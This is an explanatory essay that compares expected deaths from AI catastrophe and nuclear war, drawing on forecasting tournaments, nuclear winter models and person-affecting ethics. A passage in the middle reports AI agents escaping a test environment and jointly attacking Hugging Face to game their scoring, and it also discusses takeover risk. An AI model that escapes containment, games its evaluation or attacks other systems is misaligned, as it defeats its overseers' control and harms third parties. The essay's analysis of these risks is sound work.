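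In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and closely examined why they disagreed. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group had eleven experts, found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement, which promotes using evidence to do the most good. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

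The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, leaving them about 20 percentage points apart. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another severe outcome, such as a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. In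 *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director takes this as evidence that much of the dispute is about timing.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether society would respond in time, and whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned group replied that past frequencies are a poor guide to an unprecedented event.

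It is hard to choose between the two medians. If people with good forecasting records spend 80 hours on an argument and remain unconvinced, that counts against the argument. But, as with nuclear war, those records come from questions about the near future, few of which concerned anything as unusual as machines more capable than humans. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so a figure halfway between the two medians would not represent the opinion of any wider group.

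This project's definition of catastrophe also makes its figures hard to use for counting deaths. Apart from extinction, it covers only a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that killed billions but left several million survivors in an economy run by machines would not qualify. Both groups also estimated the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. These estimates may include causes other than AI, but the sceptics' figure is about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. People who think AI is very unlikely to end humanity may still think mass death is much more likely.

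### Forecasts of deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute started a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in 2025. The topics of the panel's first survey included AI's effect on society by 2040. The ninth survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
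|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

These estimates are the most useful for comparing expected deaths, because they don't count people who survive a loss of power towards the threshold. The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is about half the experts', a much smaller gap than the one between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023. The 2023 gap was larger partly because that project selected participants for their disagreement, and partly because extinction is a much more extreme event than the death of a tenth of humanity.

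The survey covers any AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so the toll could be anywhere from about 820 million to 8.2 billion. The answers also depend on how forecasters assign causes. Some who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI thought it was becoming involved in every possible route to disaster, which could include nuclear war. Others treated the main non-AI risks as largely separate.

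Low forecasts may also reflect confidence that governments will regulate AI, more than confidence that AI is safe. Some forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The forecasts would no longer apply if governments took them as a reason to do less about the risk.

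### Early or late arrival

The annual risk from AI depends on when highly capable systems arrive. Suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over the 74 years from 2027, this is 0.07% a year. If all the danger instead falls in the ten years after highly capable AI arrives, the annual probability during those years is

1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.51%

If AI arrives at the end of 2030, the whole 5% risk falls between 2031 and 2040, whereas if it arrives at the end of 2050, there is no risk before 2051. Someone who gives each date a 50% chance would put the risk in a year such as 2035 at about 0.26%, half the 0.51% annual risk if AI arrives at the end of 2030.

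Median forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) range from around 2030 to 2050. In an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, reported in Romanian in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore around 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

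Part of the twenty-year gap comes from different definitions. In the Cybernews poll, AGI meant a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The Forecasting Research Institute required a system to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect full automation of every occupation until 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain this 56-year difference.

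A takeover could also come later than AGI, because it might require much greater abilities or control of factories and robots. The AGI forecasts themselves have a weak basis. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, and that past forecasters tended to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they made their predictions. By contrast, the AI Impacts median moved 17 years earlier between 2022 and 2024, from 2059 to 2042.

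The following table converts the panel's 2026 forecasts of deaths caused by AI into an average annual probability for each period, counting four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030.

| Group | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Superforecasters | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
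| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

The experts' overall figures spread the risk almost evenly over time. This could reflect uncertainty about when AI will become dangerous, rather than a belief that the danger will be the same every year. But even assuming rapid progress, their figures imply about as much risk between 2051 and 2100 as before 2051, so they don't seem to expect a single dangerous decade after which the world is safe.

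Rapid progress also increases the total risk of a catastrophe by 2100, from 2% to 10%. Both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters thought this was because society and governments would have less time to adapt. Rapid progress therefore raises expected deaths among people alive today both by bringing the danger sooner and by making a catastrophe more likely.

Hubinger's estimate is far outside this range. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years works out to about 1% a year, which is more than ten times the experts' current rate for an event that only has to kill a tenth of humanity.

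### What recent progress and incidents tell us

The panel made its forecasts of AI deaths before an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Smartmania reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored and outwit it.

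People who fear an AI takeover see the incident as evidence that AI agents can already cooperate on a large scale to do something their makers did not intend. The agents broke into another company's computers for a test score, so they did not need a harmful final goal to behave harmfully. More capable systems could do the same for a more important goal, and might hide it better. Researchers had predicted such behaviour on theoretical grounds for years.

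Sceptics can reasonably reply that breaking into a company is very different from killing 820 million people. The agents did not try to kill anyone, and hacking skill does not give an AI control of laboratories, weapons or the supplies it would need to keep running. The incident makes loss of control more plausible but gives little information about how many people such a loss would kill.

Some AI systems can now propose and test changes to their own programs, including changes that make them better at making further changes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that such results do not by themselves show that general intelligence will keep accelerating. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who were divided over whether this acceleration is possible and how dangerous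 it would be. If it did occur, forecasts that assume slow progress would be much too low.

The evidence on misuse is also incomplete. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI has helped scientists design new viruses, which suggests that it could help design dangerous ones too. But someone would still have to make the virus, keep it infectious and spread it, and AI might help other people detect the outbreak and develop a vaccine.

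The 2023 collaboration found that both groups would become more worried if METR or a similar body found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance by 2030. They expected it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%, still a twentieth of the concerned group's figure. The reported findings about the Hugging Face attack fall short of this, since they concern an escape from a test and not survival afterwards.

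## Which risk has the higher expected death toll?

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median forecasts imply about 103 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100 and 74 million from AI. The experts' medians imply 228 million from nuclear weapons and 467 million from AI. In more recent forecasts, the two expected death tolls are closer, and which is higher depends mostly on how many people would starve after a nuclear war.

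### Forecasters who judged both risks

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 could not be scored for accuracy in time, so on the long-range questions participants earned rewards for predicting what the others would say. Few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

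The next table combines the nuclear medians from the Forecasting Research Institute with the AI medians from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the institute. The first three columns of figures give the chance that each hazard kills more than a tenth of humanity.

| Group | Risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.074% |
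| Superforecasters | AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Nuclear | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Experts | AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 3% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a fifth as likely to kill everyone. Many participants doubted that a nuclear war could cause extinction, because it would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare people in places like the Arctic tundra and remote Pacific islands.

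The same 88 superforecasters answered both sets of questions. The expert rows come from two different groups, 13 nuclear experts and about 30 AI experts, so they don't show how any one group ranked the risks. There is little sign that the nuclear experts exaggerated the danger they study. Like them, the 45 experts from other fields gave a median of 8% for nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, though their median for nuclear extinction was lower, at 0.19%.

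The experts may have been unusually worried people to begin with. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to arguments about strange disasters. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons. The comparison is therefore a little more reliable than either total, because general pessimism raises both.

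An older survey shows the same dependence on the threshold. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University asked people at a conference on global catastrophes to estimate several risks up to 2100. The medians were:

| Risk | At least 1 million deaths | At least 1 billion deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

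Respondents thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill at least a million or a billion people, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction. They seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would kill everyone. With today's population, their 5% chance of extinction from AI equals 410 million expected deaths. If we ignore disasters that kill fewer than a billion people, nuclear war matches that total only if the wars that kill more than a billion, but not everyone, kill 3.6 billion on average. The survey was informal and its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so the figures are weak evidence about the size of either risk.

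### Converting the forecasts into deaths

The XPT medians give the chance of two outcomes, so the expected deaths are

E = N × [P(extinction) + (P(catastrophe) − P(extinction)) × s]

Here N is the number of people alive, and P(catastrophe) is the chance that more than a tenth of them die. The letter s stands for the average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. Subtracting P(extinction) avoids counting extinction twice. For the superforecasters' AI forecasts, with N at 8.2 billion and s at 30%, the result is

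8.2 billion × [0.38% + (2.13% − 0.38%) × 0.3] = 74 million

The value of s must be above 10%, because only disasters above that size count. The next table uses 30% for both risks and gives expected deaths in millions. For a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, 30% is a little above the middle estimate (23%) and far below the high estimate (80%). Nobody has a comparable basis for choosing a value for AI.

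| Group | Risk | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Nuclear | 12 | 46 | 103 |
| Superforecasters | AI | 0.3 | 20 | 74 |
| Experts | Nuclear | 26 | 91 | 228 |
| Experts | AI | 10 | 186 | 467 |

Forecasts from both experts and superforecasters imply more deaths from nuclear weapons than from AI up to 2030. By 2050, the experts' forecasts imply more deaths from AI. The superforecasters' forecasts still imply more nuclear deaths in 2100, but the nuclear total falls from about 50 times the AI total in 2030 to 1.4 times in 2100.

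Changing s affects the nuclear totals more, because a larger part of the nuclear risk falls short of extinction. These are the totals for 2100, again in millions:

| Share killed short of extinction | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI | Experts: nuclear | Experts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 46 | 106 | 320 |
| 30% | 103 | 74 | 228 | 467 |
| 60% | 199 | 117 | 412 | 689 |

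The superforecasters' expected death tolls for nuclear war and AI are equal when s is about 14%. The average toll is probably higher than that, since 14% is barely above the minimum, so their medians give nuclear war the higher expected death toll under most assumptions. The experts' medians give AI the higher expected death toll for every value of s.

There is no strong reason to use the same share for both risks, though. If nuclear wars short of extinction kill 30% of humanity and AI disasters short of extinction kill 50%, the superforecasters' totals are about equal. A gap of that size is plausible if an AI seizing power would keep killing until nobody could resist. With AI's share still at 30%, the experts' order would reverse only if nuclear wars killed 69% on average, which would require nearly every such war to be close to the worst famine scenario.

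Using medians in this formula is also imprecise, because expected deaths should be calculated from means, and the median participant on extinction may not be the median participant on catastrophe. The institute found more disagreement about AI than about nuclear weapons. If that disagreement comes partly from a minority with very high estimates, using means would raise the AI total more than the nuclear total, and the superforecasters' total for nuclear war might no longer be modestly higher than their total for AI.

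Their ranking also depends on doubts about how soon AI will become highly capable. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 if AGI, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Their median was 1%, compared with the 0.225% chance of extinction from AI they had given without that assumption. Putting 1% into the formula, and leaving the chance of catastrophe at 2.13%, gives 110 million expected deaths from AI. That is slightly more than the nuclear total, and the chance of catastrophe would presumably rise too if AGI arrived by 2070.

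The AI participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth, the medians imply 50 million AI deaths for superforecasters and 88 million for AI experts, well below the nuclear experts' 228 million. But only five experts are in that top fifth, and good predictors gave lower estimates for every risk, so their nuclear total would be lower too. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and talk to each other a lot, so their scores may not reflect better judgement about the year 2100.

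People may not be able to express such small probabilities reliably. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people asked for the odds of extinction gave answers about a million times lower than people asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute said in reply to a comment that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested it on them. If participants did overstate small probabilities, correcting for it would reduce the AI totals more than the nuclear totals, because extinction accounts for 31 million of the superforecasters' 74 million AI deaths but only 6 million of their 103 million nuclear deaths.

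### How the AI forecasts have held up

The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a leaked estimate put the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $63 million. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had also given chances of 7% to 20% to the results AI achieved on three standard tests of AI models, and experts had given them 21% to 44%.

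This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how fast AI will advance. It is weaker evidence about deaths, because a forecaster who misjudged mathematics scores could still be right that AI won't kill 800 million people. Most participants already thought AGI was likely by 2100. If it arrives earlier than they expected, that most clearly affects the AI totals for 2030 and 2050, which were low partly because participants thought dangerous systems were a long way off.

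Forecasters have reacted differently to AI's progress. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. But the superforecasters on the institute's 2026 panel gave a median of 2.4% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, hardly more than the 2.13% from the XPT's superforecasters. The 2026 experts gave 5%, less than half the XPT experts' 12%, though the panel had different members.

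Using the 2026 figure of 5% for the chance of AI catastrophe reverses the experts' ranking. Dividing the XPT experts' 467 million expected AI deaths by their 12% chance of catastrophe gives a conditional death toll of 3.9 billion. A 5% chance of that toll gives about 195 million expected deaths by 2100, slightly fewer than the nuclear experts' 228 million. The ranking appeared to hold for every value of s, but it depends on which AI experts we ask.

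### What AI risk would match nuclear war?

The break-even probability is the chance of extinction from AI at which expected deaths from the two risks are equal. It equals the expected nuclear deaths divided by 8.2 billion. In the 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The next table shows the break-even probabilities for these forecasts.

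| Average deaths in such a war | Expected deaths at 5% | Break-even AI risk by 2045 | Expected deaths at 1% | Break-even AI risk by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25 million | 0.3% | 5 million | 0.06% |
| 2 billion | 100 million | 1.2% | 20 million | 0.24% |
| 5 billion | 250 million | 3% | 50 million | 0.6% |

Some estimates of AI risk are high or low enough to give the same ranking for every nuclear scenario in the table. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is over three times the highest break-even probability, so AI would have the higher expected death toll. Nuclear war would rank higher under the XPT superforecasters' 0.03% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, which is below every entry. The XPT's AI experts gave 1.1%, close to the break-even for a 5% chance of a war that kills 2 billion.

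These comparisons leave out AI disasters that some people survive, but the 2026 panel's forecasts include them. Interpolating the panel's medians gives a chance of about 1.6% (experts) or 0.7% (superforecasters) that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2045. The XPT forecasts imply that such a catastrophe would kill an average of 3.9 billion people according to the experts and 3.5 billion according to the superforecasters. With those death tolls, the expected AI deaths are 61 million for the experts and 24 million for the superforecasters.

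To match those totals, a nuclear catastrophe would have to kill 1.2 billion people on average given the experts' probabilities, or 2.4 billion given the superforecasters'. The table below uses the low, middle and high estimates of nuclear death tolls to test this. It assumes that a quarter of nuclear catastrophes are Russia–NATO wars, which kill as many people as a US–Russian war would, and that the rest kill as many as an India–Pakistan war would. All figures are in millions of deaths.

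| Nuclear estimate | Average toll | Experts: nuclear | Experts: AI | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 3 | 61 | 0.6 | 24 |
| Middle | 730 | 37 | 61 | 7 | 24 |
| High | 3,650 | 183 | 61 | 37 | 24 |

AI has the higher expected death toll under the low and middle estimates, and nuclear war has the higher one under the high estimate. Using the experts' figures, nuclear war ranks higher overall if there is more than a 17% chance that the high estimate is right and the middle estimate is right otherwise. Using the superforecasters' figures, that chance would have to be more than 57%.

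If we accept the experts' probabilities, nuclear war has the higher expected death toll only if the chance of very heavy soot combined with a collapse in food exports is more than about one in six. The dispute over soot is unsettled enough that a reasonable person could put the chance above or below that. The calculation is approximate, because a war over Taiwan or Korea might be very different from one in South Asia, and the two sets of forecasts come from different people in different years.

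### A much lower estimate of nuclear deaths

Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, thinks estimates like these greatly exaggerate the danger from nuclear war. He estimates an expected toll of about 1.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, or roughly 110,000 deaths worldwide. The XPT superforecasters' total works out to about 1.3 million a year, nearly 12 times as many.

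His reasoning is easiest to follow in his earlier analysis, *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war*. It uses Metaculus forecasts from the late summer of 2023 and covers the years up to 2050:

| Step | Grilo's value |
|---|---|
| Chance that someone attacks with a nuclear weapon | 32% |
| Chance that the war then grows to at least 1,070 detonations | 10.3% |
| Average number of detonations in a war that large | 2,090 |
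| Share of those aimed at cities | 21.5% |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere | 22 Tg |
| Share of humanity that starves because of the cooling | 4.4% |

With a population of 8.86 billion by then, a large war would cause 392 million famine deaths. At a 3.3% chance of such a war, that is 12.9 million expected deaths, or about 500,000 a year. Grilo thinks the explosions would kill nearly as many people as the famine, which brings the total to over 900,000 expected deaths a year.

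Most of the difference from the famine models comes from two choices. Grilo assumes only about a fifth of warheads hit cities, while Xia and colleagues assume all of them do. He also assumes that food trade continues and that people adapt. For similar amounts of soot, this gives him a death rate of 4.4%, compared with 14% to 21% under Xia and colleagues' standard assumptions. He calculates that a complete loss of food trade would roughly double his rate to 9.4%, and that with no adaptation either, it would be about 25%.

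His treatment of the soot dispute is harder to defend. He derives one figure for soot per kiloton from the Los Alamos work and another, 68 times as large, from the Rutgers and Colorado work. He then takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product. With the low figure alone, a large war would cause about 47 million famine deaths, and with the high figure about 3.2 billion. If each team is equally likely to be right, the expected toll is the average of the two, 1.6 billion, or four times Grilo's 392 million. His later calculation of extinction risk also supports a much higher expected toll, because it uses a range of soot values whose average is about nine times the geometric mean.

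Metaculus forecasters were also far more pessimistic about the death toll. They gave a 45% chance that a large nuclear war would kill over 4 billion people, which implies at least 1.8 billion deaths on average. When a commenter raised this, Grilo replied that the forecast seemed too pessimistic, but that it covered deaths from every cause and might include a war fought partly with biological weapons or AI.

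The lower figure of 110,000 deaths a year comes from Grilo's adjustments to *Resilience to nuclear and volcanic winter*, a report from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH). CEARCH describes its method in *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*. It puts the chance of a war with at least 100 detonations involving the major powers at about 0.1% a year. If a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs hit cities, it treats almost any amount of soot between 0.0044 and 5 Tg as possible, but considers amounts towards the low end most likely.

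Farmland cools by less than 1 °C in about 80% of the large wars in CEARCH's model, and by 4 °C or more in only 1%. The expected toll from nuclear winter is 75,000 deaths a year, or about 75 million per large war. CEARCH contrasts this with the view that a nuclear winter that kills billions has a 1% chance of happening each year, which would mean tens of millions of expected deaths a year.

Mike Hinge of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters objected that CEARCH had averaged two incompatible views. A great deal of soot rises if firestorms form and hardly any if they don't, so he thinks the model should start with the chance of firestorms. He added that the Los Alamos simulations can't reproduce the tall plume that rose over Hiroshima. He and his colleagues also expect larger wars than CEARCH does, because a government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a strong reason to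 launch them.

CEARCH replied that it had found no fair way to estimate the chance of firestorms and that its range was highly subjective. It conceded that it might have compounded several small optimistic errors. In its original model, cooling exceeded 0.66 °C in a quarter of cases. That threshold rose only to 1.24 °C when CEARCH limited the model to wars with over 1,000 detonations, but to 3 °C when it instead assumed soot of at least a tenth of the Rutgers and Colorado figure. So Hinge's objection about firestorms matters more than his objection about the number of warheads.

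If Grilo's estimate of 110,000 expected deaths a year from nuclear war is right, a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is enough to match it. Even the 0.12% median that sceptical forecasters gave in 2023 for existential catastrophe from AI would then make the two risks about equal. But Grilo is doubtful about the risk from AI as well. He starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, and multiplies that chance by ten to allow for what is unusual about AI. This gives 82,000 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than from nuclear war.

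The same person puts the annual chance of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, over a million times below his figure for AI, so he recommends that anyone trying to prevent extinction focus on AI. But his estimates imply nearly equal expected deaths among people alive today from the two risks. His AI figure omits disasters that kill many people without causing extinction, and including them could easily make AI's expected death toll higher.

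### Nuclear wars that AI starts

Some XPT participants named nuclear weapons as one way an AI could cause a catastrophe, and the nuclear question covered any incident involving nuclear weapons, regardless of who or what started it. The superforecasters' figures of 103 million and 74 million may therefore include some of the same deaths.

This overlap can affect the ranking. Suppose both of the superforecasters' totals include 28 million expected deaths from nuclear wars that AI starts. Someone measuring the danger AI adds to the world would count those deaths only under AI, which lowers the nuclear total to about 74 million and makes the two risks equal. Someone who wants to know how many people would survive if nuclear weapons didn't exist would count them only under nuclear weapons, which lowers the AI total to 46 million.

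An overlap of 28 million would be more than a third of the superforecasters' AI total. That seems high, since participants also named engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains and new technologies as ways AI could kill people. But the institute did not ask how much of the risk comes from each. Participants also listed AI's effect on nuclear risk as a major uncertainty, so the true overlap could be larger than their forecasts allow for.

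## Who still counts if the catastrophe comes decades from now?

The totals for 2100 use a population of 8.2 billion for each catastrophe, whether it happens next year or in 2099. By 2099 most people alive today will have died of other causes, and others will have been born. Some person-affecting views count the people born later and some do not, so the date of a catastrophe matters as well as its size.

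### Present, necessary and actual people

*Ethics of existential risk*, a reference article, cites the philosopher Jan Narveson's *Moral problems of population* (1973) for the view that future or contingent people do not matter morally. Those are different groups, though. A future person is anyone not yet born, while a contingent person is someone whose existence depends on what we choose. Philosophers have drawn the line in at least three places:

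- Presentism: only people alive now matter.
- Necessitarianism: people matter if they will exist whatever we choose.
- Actualism: anyone who will in fact exist matters.

Presentism has trouble with delayed harm. Someone who buries a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years will kill nobody who is alive now, so a presentist has no obvious reason to object. Presentists must also expect to change their minds about who matters, because a child who will be born in 2040 doesn't matter to them today but will matter fully in 2041, when it may be too late to protect her. A presentist can reply that the bomb harms living people because they care about their descendants. That makes the bomb slightly bad, but for an odd reason, since it would be harmless if nobody alive cared.

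Necessitarianism handles the bomb better, but it faces Derek Parfit's non-identity problem (*Reasons and Persons*, 1984). Which child a couple has depends on exactly when they conceive. Any policy large enough to affect daily life soon changes who is born, so after a few decades hardly any of the children being born would have existed under a different policy. Taken strictly, necessitarianism then gives almost the same count as presentism. Christopher Meacham has developed one reply, which matches each person in one outcome with a counterpart in the other, even if they are different individuals. The child born in 2040 then counts because some child would have been born in her place. This avoids the problem but loosens the view's original idea that an outcome must be worse for a particular person.

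Josh Parsons has defended actualism, and Caspar Hare has pressed the main objection to it: the right choice can depend on what we end up choosing. If a couple has a child who suffers terribly, the child exists, so the couple did wrong. If they don't, no child exists whose suffering could have been a reason against having one. An actualist can reply that people should look for a choice they could still defend afterwards, which here means not having the child. This problem matters little for counting deaths, because everyone a catastrophe kills exists when it happens.

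Many people who hold person-affecting views also think that creating a miserable life is bad, but that creating a happy one is not good. If they give equal weight to people at all times, they may have to welcome extinction because it prevents future misery. They can reply that killing everyone alive is a grave harm in itself, but whether that harm outweighs all later suffering depends on how much suffering they expect.

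Parfit also compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and he thought the step from 99% to 100% was the larger loss. Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, quote his reason, that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* points out that the order reverses for anyone who counts only the present generation. The first step then kills 8.1 billion people and the second kills another 82 million. On that view, it matters very little that a nuclear war would probably leave some survivors on remote islands.

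### How fast the present generation disappears

*Two-Thirds of the World Doesn't Exist Yet* (Szczepanski, 2026), a student study, splits the United Nations population projections into people born by 2024 and people born later. The second group makes up 9% of the world's population in 2030, becomes the majority in 2064 and reaches 87.3% in 2100. That leaves about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of those alive today, still living in 2100.

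*How many children under 5 worldwide?* (Liu, 2024) projects 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050, nearly all of them born after today. Subtracting them from a world population of 9.66 billion leaves about 6.4 billion people who are alive today and would still be alive then.

| Year | World population | Present generation still alive | Share of today's people | Their ages | Average years left | Total years left |
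|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion | 100% | All | 45 | 370 billion |
| 2050 | 9.7 billion | 6.4 billion | 78% | About 25 and over | 32 | 205 billion |
| 2075 | 10.2 billion | 3.9 billion | 48% | About 50 and over | 20 | 78 billion |
| 2100 | 10.2 billion | 1.3 billion | 16% | About 75 and over | 9 | 12 billion |

The 2075 row is an interpolation between 2064 and 2100. A partial check on it is the report by UNFPA, the UN's population fund, that 20.7% of the world will be 65 or older in 2074. That is about 2.1 billion people, all of them alive today. The other 1.8 billion in the row would be between about 50 and 64.

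The years left are also approximate. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives a life expectancy at birth of 73.3 years now and 77.4 in 2054. According to IPS's *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025), a 65-year-old can expect about 18 more years now and 22 in 2100, and an 80-year-old about 8 now and 11 in 2100. The table's figures come from interpolating between these ages and dates, then averaging over the people still alive.

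The total years of life remaining to people alive today fall much faster than their number, because the survivors are older. By 2075, about half of them will have died, but their total remaining years will have fallen by almost four-fifths. Nearly everyone who lives to 2100 is a child or teenager now. In a similar projection for the United States, Meep, who writes about pensions and mortality, finds that 15% of the 2023 population would be alive in 2098 and 93% of those survivors were 20 or younger in 2023.

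If humanity died out in 2075, a presentist would count 3.9 billion deaths and an actualist 10.2 billion.

### A steady nuclear risk and a decade of AI risk

To isolate the effect of time, suppose nuclear war and AI each have an expected toll of 100 million deaths by 2100, before any adjustment for replacement. The nuclear risk is the same every year from 2027. All of the AI risk falls within ten years of the arrival of highly capable systems, and the table shows results for three possible dates for that decade.

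| Risk | Expected deaths among people alive now | Years of life they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 2027 to 2100 | 60 million | 1.8 billion |
| AI, 2031 to 2040 | 91 million | 3.6 billion |
| AI, 2051 to 2060 | 71 million | 2.1 billion |
| AI, 2081 to 2090 | 35 million | 0.5 billion |

If an AI catastrophe came in the 2030s, 90% of people alive today would still be living, compared with an average of 60% for a nuclear war whose risk stays constant over time. Counting only people alive today, expected deaths from AI would therefore be 1.5 times those from nuclear war, and the years of life lost would be double. If the AI danger came in the 2080s instead, nuclear war would have 1.7 times the expected deaths and more than three times the years lost. AI has the higher expected deaths if the danger comes before around 2065, and the greater loss of years if it comes before around 2060.

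Counting only people alive today could reverse a close ranking. The XPT superforecasters' median forecasts imply 103 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons and 74 million from AI. If all of that AI risk fell in the 2030s and the nuclear risk were steady, the expected deaths among people alive today would be 67 million from AI and 62 million from nuclear weapons.

The superforecasters, however, put most of the AI risk after 2050. The next table uses the XPT participants' own dates, with the risk spread evenly within each period. A presentist counts about 98% of the deaths before 2031, 87% of those between 2031 and 2050, and 48% of those after 2050. The third row instead counts everyone alive when the catastrophe happens, so its totals grow with the world's population. Actualists and necessitarians who accept counterparts would both use that row.

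| Who counts | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI | Experts: nuclear | Experts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant 8.2 billion people | 103 million | 74 million | 228 million | 467 million |
| Only people alive now | 69 million | 43 million | 148 million | 298 million |
| Everyone alive at the time | 120 million | 89 million | 268 million | 554 million |
| Years of life lost, people alive now | 2.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 4.8 billion | 9.3 billion |

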